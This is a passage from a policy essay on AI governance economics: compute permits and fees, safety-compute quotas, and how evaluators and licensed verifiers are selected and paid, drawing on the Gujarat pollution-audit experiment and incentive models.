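Their own permit scheme aims instead to reduce emissions and help smaller companies. It would cap the power used for inference (running a finished model for customers) but not for training. Each company would receive free allowances equal to the number of calculations it performs × an efficiency benchmark × an adjustment factor.

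In their model, a company's errors fall in proportion to 1/x^k as it uses more computation *x*. Each unit costs *a* to run, and an allowance for it costs *b*. The company's best choice is

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

If *k* is 1 and *a* is 0.01, a company uses 10 units without the scheme (when *b* is 0). An allowance price of 0.01 cuts this to about 7.1. But the free allowances are fixed in the proof, whereas under the allocation rule they grow with output. A company that exactly meets the benchmark would eventually receive a free allowance for every extra unit it used, so it would have little reason to cut back, though it would still gain by using less power per calculation.

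Like a flat token tax, the scheme does not exempt safety checks. The adjustment factor could include a risk weight, since Bornstein and Bedi already suggest lowering the factor for companies that use dirty energy or broke the rules the previous year.

Even a perfectly enforced cap limits compute rather than harm. A large weather model might need more permits than a small model trained on dangerous virology data. Ten permits could cover one large run or ten small ones. If the most powerful models are the most dangerous, the large run should cost more than the ten small ones combined. Christoph therefore sees permits as one layer of regulation, alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses.

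### A fee based on expert estimates of risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a fee instead of a cap. Under its AI Disaster Insurance Program, developers would pay the government for each large training run, and the government would cover disasters too big for any developer or insurer to pay for. Collecting the money in advance addresses the judgment-proof problem. For a catastrophe that even a government could not pay for, the fee works as a tax rather than as insurance.

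The fee would depend on "effective compute", the number of calculations multiplied by an official estimate of how efficient training methods have become. The fee would therefore rise as algorithms improve, as long as officials keep the estimate up to date.

A government agency would estimate the damage each type of disaster would do, and experts would estimate in a survey how likely a training run is to cause it. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee for that risk would be $100 million. The survey would take place about once a year, and a developer that had not taken part in the latest one could not train a new frontier model.

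The experts cannot be paid for being right, because the disaster may never happen. Trout would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = log(actual share / predicted share)

If 30 percent of experts say the risk is above 1 in 10,000 and the group had predicted 20 percent, that answer scores 0.41 and the opposite answer scores −0.13. Another part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Each person then expects their true view to be more common than the group predicts, so honest answers earn the most if most of the others are honest too.

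Developers have a reason to understate the risk because they pay the fee. Trout suggests making independent experts the great majority of respondents, paying much more for good answers, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The last option would tempt developers to exaggerate their rivals' risks. Trout sees this as a way to discourage collusion, but it could also make everyone's fee too high. The method rewards sincere answers whether or not they are accurate, so the fee will be wrong if most experts share a mistake. Trout reports that existing studies agree with the theory but says more tests are needed.

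He criticises an older US scheme that charged nuclear plants according to their maximum power output. Operators could lower the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely. A fee based only on effective compute would have the same fault. To cut the fee from $100 million to $50 million for a developer that halves its risk, the experts would have to judge that developer's safeguards, and the developer would stand to save $50 million if they judged in its favour.

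Trout would use some of the revenue to match developers' contributions to safety research, through a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the individual contributions to it. If ten developers give $10,000 each, the project receives (10 × 100)² = $1 million, of which the government pays $900,000. If a single developer gives the same $100,000 total, the government adds nothing.

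The formula suits research that benefits all ten developers. An extra dollar from any of them adds about $10 to the project, which compensates for each receiving only a tenth of the benefit. But a single developer that pretended to be ten could collect the same subsidy, so the government would have to verify the contributors' identities.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Companies can also reserve compute for safety without putting a price on it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a new team to lead the work.

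The promised 20 percent applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and the company went on to use 1,000 over the four years, the 20 units promised would be 2 percent of the total.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for GPUs. One source said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It disbanded the team in May 2024.

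According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team got about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. That is well below 5 percent a year, but it would fit the reading of the promise in which most of the compute came at the end. The promise was worded so loosely that OpenAI could fall far behind without clearly breaking it.

OpenAI said in 2024 that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also said in the announcement that the new team's work would be in addition to existing efforts to make models such as ChatGPT safer, so counting those efforts towards the 20 percent would contradict it.

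### Proposals for a required share

Several proposals from 2026 would set an amount of compute for safety and have someone check that companies meet it. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that leading US developers use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, to limit how much compute companies could misuse while regulators worked out the rules. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety non-profits.

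ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants the same share by the time models reach a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25 percent figure comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that often goes on safety. That is a weak basis for deciding how many chips AI safety needs, and ptd accepts that 25 percent would not be enough.

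In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose requiring companies to publish audited reports of how they use compute, then limiting the share that goes to capability research. In their example, that share falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and the share for other research, including safety, from 4 to 11 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year.

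If a limit applies only to the share of compute used for capability research, the amount can still grow as a company's total compute grows. If the company in the example has 100 units of compute, its capability research falls from 64 units to 19. If its total compute then triples, 19 percent is 57 units, which reverses most of the reduction.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, suggests encouraging companies to move compute into safety or practical applications only once AI-run research crosses agreed risk thresholds. It also suggests that the government subsidise compute for alignment teams, which would make safety research cheaper but would not require companies to do any.

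Anthropic has already moved some resources voluntarily. It said on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks and had moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and compliance work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). More than 100 other employees were due to follow. Outsiders can't convert these staff numbers into a share of compute.

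### What counts as safety compute

Suppose a law requires AI companies to use 25 percent of their compute for safety research. One company uses 5 percent for research that everyone agrees is about safety, and another 20 percent to train models to follow instructions, which makes them both safer and easier to sell. If it counts both as safety research, it complies without changing how it uses its compute.

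The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from compute reserved for safety. Suppose an improvement in capability costs $20 million of compute and is worth $50 million to a company that keeps it secret, but only $10 million if rivals can copy it. The company would not develop it on compute whose results it had to publish. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company published what it was required to, which is easier than deciding what each experiment was for.

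Requiring publication can also discourage real safety research, because a company may avoid testing its newest model if the published code would reveal how the model works. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions, but companies could use any exception to hide capability research. As an alternative to publication, it proposes keeping the work private and having auditors judge both its purpose and how much it would improve the company's models.

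If a company relabels other jobs as safety work, its records should show it. The website for Dean and Larsen's (2026) proposal describes a database that would list each job's GPU-hours, chip type, user, model and data. If the safety share jumps from 5 to 25 percent while the same people run the same jobs on the same data, the company has only changed the labels.

The pace of progress is another clue. If it varies with the square root of compute, as in Gan's scenario, cutting capability research from 50 to 30 percent of compute should slow progress by about 23 percent. It would be suspicious if progress didn't slow at all, although better algorithms could also explain that.

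These checks depend on auditors seeing all the compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs audited compute reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen think a determined cheat could get around basic records, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, the error would be larger than the 5 percent safety minimum that the AI Futures Project would start with.

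The records should also distinguish between types of chip. A B200 does more computation per hour than an H100, so a company could meet a target in GPU-hours by giving its safety team the oldest hardware.

A quota has its own multitask problem, because auditors can count hours of safety research more easily than they can judge its value. A company that spends $10 billion a year on compute would have to spend $2.5 billion on safety research. For a safety team of about 25 people, the size of OpenAI's when the company closed it, that is $100 million per person, and much of it could go to experiments that nobody needs. Starting with a low minimum gives the company time to hire people who can use the chips well.

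### Public compute

Governments can also give researchers compute directly. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on government systems and systems that companies contribute, and reviewers choose among the projects. The university that lost the auction to the advertiser could get compute this way.

A larger programme is the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in compute credits and science tools to it in October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $2.4 billion would rent about 110,000 chips for a year, or about 55,000 if the companies valued their credits at a list price of $5. The White House did not explain how it calculated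 the values, how long delivery would take or how agencies would divide the credits. Some of these details are also missing from OpenAI's pledge.

The mission's goals include energy, health and space, and safety researchers would benefit only if the agencies chose to fund them. A government that wants public compute to support safety should therefore reserve part of it for safety research and publish how much those researchers receive.

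### Taxes or caps when harm is uncertain

A regulator can set the price of compute with a tax and let developers decide how much to use, or cap the quantity and let the permit market set the price. A regulator that knew everything could get the same result with either. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the regulator's knowledge is incomplete.

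Suppose the regulator expects each unit of compute to be worth $1 million less to developers than the one before, starting from $100 million. It also expects the fiftieth unit to do $50 million of harm. It can therefore charge a tax of $50 million per unit or issue 50 permits. But the units may all turn out to be worth $20 million more than expected or all $20 million less, with equal probability. Developers would use 70 units in the first case and 30 in the second under the tax, but 50 in both cases under the permits. The table shows how far each policy falls short of the best possible result.

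| Harm from each extra unit | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Always $50 million | $0 | $200 million |
| $50 million at the fiftieth unit, rising by $1.5 million per unit | $180 million | $80 million |
| $70 million when compute is worth more than expected, $30 million when it is worth less | $200 million | $0 |

The first two rows illustrate Weitzman's rule that a cap is better than a tax if the harm from each extra unit rises faster than its value to developers falls, and worse if the harm rises more slowly. Carbon emissions from a data centre resemble the first row, because each extra tonne does about as much damage as the one before. The second row is closer to a case where a little more compute could produce a much more dangerous model.

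Uncertainty about harm does not by itself favour either policy. If compute is worth exactly what the regulator expected, developers use 50 units under both, however harmful those units prove to be. The uncertainty becomes an argument for a cap when harm and profit rise together, as in the third row, a case Robert Stavins analysed in 1996. AI could plausibly work this way, since a breakthrough that makes models more profitable may also make them more dangerous.

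The case for a cap is also stronger when regulators know how much compute is dangerous. If they knew that 60 units were enough to train a model that could design a pandemic virus, they should cap single runs below 60 units. But if the danger point could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 units, each extra unit adds about the same small chance of reaching it. Expected harm per unit is then nearly constant, which favours a tax. Better evidence about where dangerous capabilities appear would strengthen the case for a cap, even if it did not change the estimate of total harm.

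A regulator can also give each developer a fixed quota and forbid trading. Suppose one more unit of compute is worth $80 million to developer A and $30 million to developer B, but would do $70 million of harm if A used it and $10 million if B did. If A bought B's permit, the two developers together would gain $50 million, but harm would rise by $60 million, leaving society $10 million worse off. A fixed quota would prevent the trade. So would a risk weight of 3 for A and 1 for B, because A would then need three permits for the unit and would pay at most $26.7 million for each, so B would keep its own. If A gamed its evaluation and got a weight of 1, the trade would go ahead.

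## Choosing who selects and pays the evaluator

If an evaluator's verdict can triple the number of permits a developer needs, the developer has good reason to care who the evaluator is. Letting the developer choose and pay the evaluator gives the evaluator a reason to avoid displeasing it. Suppose an evaluator hopes for ten more contracts from a client, each worth $200,000 in profit, and believes that one harsh report would cut its chance of getting them from 90 to 40 percent. The report would then cost it $1 million in expected profit, even if nobody offers a bribe and the fee doesn't depend on the result.

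Letting developers choose their evaluators makes false clearances more likely, even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would each independently miss a certain danger 20 percent of the time. If a developer must accept one of them at random, the chance of a false clearance is 20 percent. That chance rises to 67 percent if the developer can hire them in turn, hide the bad reports and publish the first good one.

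### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

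As safeguards, the system required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and limited them to 15 plants a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

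Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. For two years, 240 plants stayed in the old system and 233 randomly chosen plants entered a new one, which differed in four ways:

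- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically 10 days after the original visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

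Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many false readings were just below the limit, probably because exceptionally clean readings would have attracted attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent.

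Audit firms reported more truthfully when the plant was not their employer. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 did in the second. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself across the two systems, so it was not simply the result of honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so an accurate report carried the most risk for those plants. An accurate evaluation of an AI model may have much less effect if nobody acts on it.

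Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change needs the others. A better-paid auditor could still accept money from the plant for a false report if nobody repeated the readings. Repeating the readings would achieve little if plants could still choose an auditor known for leniency. An assigned auditor would still skip some of the work if the fee didn't cover it.

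Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been inventing readings would spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit to do the work properly. The best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the worst-paid, so the bonus alone did not make honest work profitable. Auditors probably also feared losing future assignments or their certification. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the bonus improved accuracy further in the second year.

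This case is an imperfect guide to designing AI evaluation. Another team can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later, but a second AI evaluator may miss a hidden danger for the same reason as the first. The experiment also did not test whether an industry would pay for auditors it could not choose, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves. It lasted only two years, which gave plants and auditors little time to find new ways to collude.

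### Credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually pay an agency to rate the bonds, and investors rely on the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest being paid by the issuer affects the rating. One of them, by Strobl and Xia, compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Different rating methods could explain a constant gap, but they less easily explain one that grows with the business at stake.

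Griffin and Tang studied one agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings judged the securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had the expertise to produce better ratings. These studies are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because they did not randomly assign who paid, but they concern sophisticated firms with a reputation to protect.

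Reforms in finance have mostly restricted the relationship between client and auditor without ending it. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from it (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee auditors and limited the other services they could sell to clients. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left this out of the Act.

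In 2008 the New York attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. This stops an issuer from paying only when it likes the result, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

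### Who evaluates AI models now

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covered 75 release reports and found that 68 percent of evaluations were internal. Outsiders did the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per report. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' reports, and developers fund some of the evaluators that test their models. The rest of the funding for outside evaluators comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

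An evaluator with several clients depends less on any one of them, but if it can't detect some kind of problem, it will miss that problem for all of them. A count of evaluators and funders gives an afternoon's test the same weight as a month-long investigation, and it includes only those that the parties chose to disclose.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company will also aim to have a committee of its own board review its compliance by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with the auditor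 it expects to be most lenient.

### Other ways to select and pay

The conflict of interest arises because a developer can influence an evaluator both by choosing it and by paying it. The table compares five arrangements. Its last column leaves out the public, which loses under all five.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who else loses if the evaluator misses a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
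| Developer-paid | The developer | The developer | The evaluator, if the mistake becomes public |
| Government-paid | A public agency | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | The officials responsible |
| Philanthropic | A donor, though the developer controls access | The donor | The evaluator, if it loses its next grant |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Developers jointly | The evaluator, if the fund stops hiring it |
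| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy |

Having the government pay evaluators is the most direct way to remove the commercial conflict of interest. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). But government evaluators keep their salaries whether or not they look carefully, and they may lack the staff or political support to be strict. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to have failed.

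Donors have no product to sell, but Koivula and Tlaie describe donor support as unpredictable and too small for the work required. A charity also cannot force a developer to hand over an unreleased model. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may lose access to the developer's models even if it keeps its grant, so the developer has influence over the evaluator without paying it.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay jointly into an AI Assessment Fund. Each would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and an independent non-profit would select and pay the evaluators. They estimate the contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, close to what large US companies pay for financial audits. They base this on total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, so a company that also builds warehouses or offices would pay less.

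The fund resembles Gujarat's central pool, but it would begin with voluntary contributions from companies convened by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If five companies each paid $50 million, any of them could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget after a report it disliked. A compulsory levy would remove that threat and stop a company from leaving the cost to its rivals.

Koivula and Tlaie would also make evaluators rotate between companies after a set period. This would reduce personal ties, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports. An auditor about to lose one client still wants a reputation for being easy to work with so that other plants will hire it. Rotation should help more when the fund chooses the next evaluator.

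Even a well-run fund doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Evaluators often recruit from AI companies, whose former employees may hold shares they can't yet sell. Someone with $1 million of a developer's shares would lose $50,000 if a critical report lowered their value by 5 percent. Other staff may hope to work for the developer later. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want rules on who counts as independent and a protected way for evaluators to report interference.

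### Insurance and its limits

Unlike most of these buyers, an insurer loses money when an evaluation is wrong. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* therefore proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that accepted a flattering report would charge too little for the cover and later have to pay the claims. The idea has a precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection organisations.

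An insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit. Suppose a policy pays up to $500 million, and a $2 million evaluation would halve the risk of an accident. If the accident has a 2 percent chance of happening and would use up the whole policy, the evaluation saves the insurer $5 million in expected claims and is worth buying. If the accident is a $1 trillion disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the evaluation prevents $50 million of expected harm but saves the insurer only $25,000. Insurance therefore moves the judgment-proof problem from the developer to the insurer.

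AI accidents may also affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and any failure affects all of them, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million, but it has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion. It must hold far more capital to cover that risk, or refuse to cover it. Koivula and Tlaie name the systemic and global nature of AI risk as the main difficulty in using insurance to encourage evaluation.

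Some insurers have already moved towards refusing to cover AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions affect businesses that use AI more than they affect the developers of the largest models, and specialist cover is available. Munich Re, for example, has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. But a law requiring developers to buy insurance would not oblige insurers to sell it. If no insurer offered enough cover, the government would have to lower the required amount, provide the cover itself or stop developers from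 operating.

Insurance also depends on courts holding developers liable, since an insurer has no reason to investigate a harm that will never lead to a claim. An insurer can also protect itself without making anything safer, by raising the premium, excluding a danger or contesting a claim. It will fund a search for unknown dangers only if it expects the search to save it more than it costs.

### Regulatory markets and licensed verifiers

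Another approach keeps private evaluators but changes what they have to achieve. In 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets* for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could show how they would achieve those outcomes. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better or cheaper methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

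The main argument for the idea is speed. A technical rule written into law can soon be out of date, whereas a private regulator could change its tests without waiting for a legislature. Officials also understand advanced models less well than developers do. In Clark and Hadfield's version, the private regulator might also have the power to fine a company or revoke its permission to operate.

Recent bills use a more limited version, the *independent verification organisation* (IVO). An IVO is a private body that the government licenses to assess developers against safety outcomes. The non-profit Fathom has promoted the model and drafted legislation for it, building on a similar proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball.

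The most detailed federal version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Its strictest rules apply to developers that, over three years, have earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO, give it access to unredacted records and systems, and receive a report from it at least every six months. The IVO would send each report to the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad report and try another verifier.

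The July text would also require licence applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the department would write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), Congress's auditors would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent.

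The developer would still choose its IVO. A separate provision requires yearly audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans, and forbids making an auditor's pay depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but the developer could hire a different auditor the following year, and that possibility is enough to create the $1 million penalty in the example of the harsh report.

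The standard itself leaves room for leniency. An IVO would assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it. Read literally, this standard would allow a 5 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster in return for $100 billion of anticipated benefits, because the expected harm is $50 billion. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about both the benefits and the expected harm, and a developer would prefer the verifier whose estimates favored its model.

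On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill that would let states keep stricter laws, but the full text was still unavailable on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim and colleagues wrote on 4 December that the revised bill still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, and that Obernolte had not formally joined it. Another new bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, also uses IVOs but would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

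Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department and would override some state laws on outside evaluation.

States have tried the model with different rewards for developers. California's SB 813, which failed in this year's session, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. Connecticut's new AI law creates a multi-year pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification by one of them would help a company in court but not protect it completely. Virginia has ordered a study of the model.

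A legal shield makes choosing the verifier more valuable to the developer. If certification would save a developer $100 million in expected damages, it could afford to pay a lenient verifier much more than the work costs. The shield also weakens the incentive that insurance relies on, because an insurer stands to lose less when victims cannot sue the company it covers. Connecticut's partial protection reduces both problems, but it is not yet clear from the pilot how courts will treat a certificate.

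### Whether licences and competition are enough

Defenders of IVOs reply that verifiers cannot simply please their clients, because they could lose their licences. Fathom (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would make verifiers compete to improve their methods and let the government revoke a licence if a verifier's work fails in practice. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, which makes this flexibility valuable.

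Auditors compete on what their customers value. In Gujarat, auditors needed certification and could lose it, but they still undercut each other until the price of a report fell below the cost of honest measurement. An AI developer might value rigour more than a textile plant did, especially if its own customers or investors could recognise a careful verifier. But when the developer mainly needs a certificate, verifiers will compete on price, speed and the chance of passing.

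Revoking licences works only if the government discovers bad work. Suppose a careless IVO clears ten models a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. If the government waits for disasters, the IVO has a 95 percent chance of getting through its first five years without one. The FRONTIER Act would allow the department to act earlier, by revoking an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, but someone would have to re-examine those models to find this out.

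Random repeat evaluations would produce evidence much faster. If the government repeated 20 percent of evaluations, as in Gujarat, an IVO with ten a year would have an 89 percent chance of at least one repeat in its first year. Repeating two evaluations that each take a month is expensive, but a central fund could pay for it, and the threat of a repeat would affect all ten.

The government could deal with the selection problem directly by licensing IVOs and assigning one to each developer at random from those with the right expertise. IVOs would still compete to develop better methods, because accurate work could earn them more assignments. Developers could no longer choose an IVO that understands their systems, which is a real drawback if only two or three organisations can test a certain kind of model.

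### Paying for catches or for not missing

A government that pays private regulators also has to decide what to reward. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, compare two schemes in a mathematical model. A *bounty* pays a regulator for catching an unsafe company. A *vigilant incentive* pays every regulator, but takes the money back if the regulator fails to catch an unsafe company.

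Each regulator decides whether to be careful or careless. Careful work costs 1 unit more and detects an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while careless work detects nothing. Companies see this choice and then decide whether to be safe always, never, or only when they face a careful regulator.

The model's standard settings show why a company might watch its regulator so closely. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the regulator catches it, it must slow to half the safe speed. According to the formulas, a company with a safe rival earns about 49 by being safe. By being unsafe, it could earn 60 under a careless regulator but only 44 under a careful one. When both companies are unsafe and the regulator is careless, they earn 30 each, so both would be better off if neither took the risk.

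With a payment of 1.2 units, regulators earn the following:

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, careless regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The result depends on the last row. Companies respond to a careful regulator by being safe, so under a bounty the regulator catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it spent on careful work. It does better by being careless, and the companies then become unsafe. Raising the bounty doesn't help. With a bounty of 3, a careful regulator would earn 0.8 if companies were always unsafe, but its payoff would return to −1 once they responded by becoming safe.

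Under the vigilant scheme, the careful regulator keeps its payment because no unsafe company gets past it, and the careless one has to return the money. If careless regulators detect nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work. If they detect a share *p* of unsafe companies, it has to exceed

cost of careful work / (1 − p²)

so at *p* = 0.5 the payment must be more than 1.33 units. The square appears because a regulator keeps its money only if it catches both of two unsafe rivals.

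Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. With bounties, regulators ended up careless and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. Many regulators became careful with vigilant incentives, but not all, because when companies are always safe, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2 (first row of the table). Regulators therefore relax, and unsafe behaviour can return.

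Vigilant incentives can also lead to too much regulation. In the model, slowing companies down is a loss when the danger is small and the gain in speed is large. A government regulator with the same 60 percent detection rate stopped all the unsafe behaviour that is harmful in the model, but it also slowed companies in those cases. Private regulators did this less because they stop investing when careful work cannot deter anyone.

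This comparison depends on whose losses the model includes. The basic version defines social welfare as the sum of the companies' payoffs, which leaves out harm to outsiders. When Bova and colleagues added outside harm equal to 20 percent of the benefit of getting new AI quickly, regulation looked much better. They conclude that overregulation is no longer an important concern once outside harm is large enough. The case for private regulators over a government one is therefore weakest for the catastrophic risks that IVO bills are meant to address.

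The model also assumes that the government discovers every unsafe company a regulator has missed. If it discovers only a share *m*, a careless regulator usually keeps its payment, and careful work pays only when the payment exceeds 1/*m* times the extra cost of that work. If careful work costs an extra $1 million and the government finds one missed case in five, the payment must be more than $5 million. A cheaper option is to pay $1.2 million and require each regulator to deposit $4 million, which it would lose along with the payment if the government found a miss. Bova and colleagues agree that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies itself, and they warn that a business that can lose its income over one mistake may not attract many regulators.

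The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences works much like a vigilant incentive. An IVO could lose its licence if an AI model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. The bill lets developers choose their verifier, whereas Bova and colleagues' model simply matches companies with regulators. Bova and colleagues do expect, however, that companies would pay more to a regulator they thought would judge them favourably.

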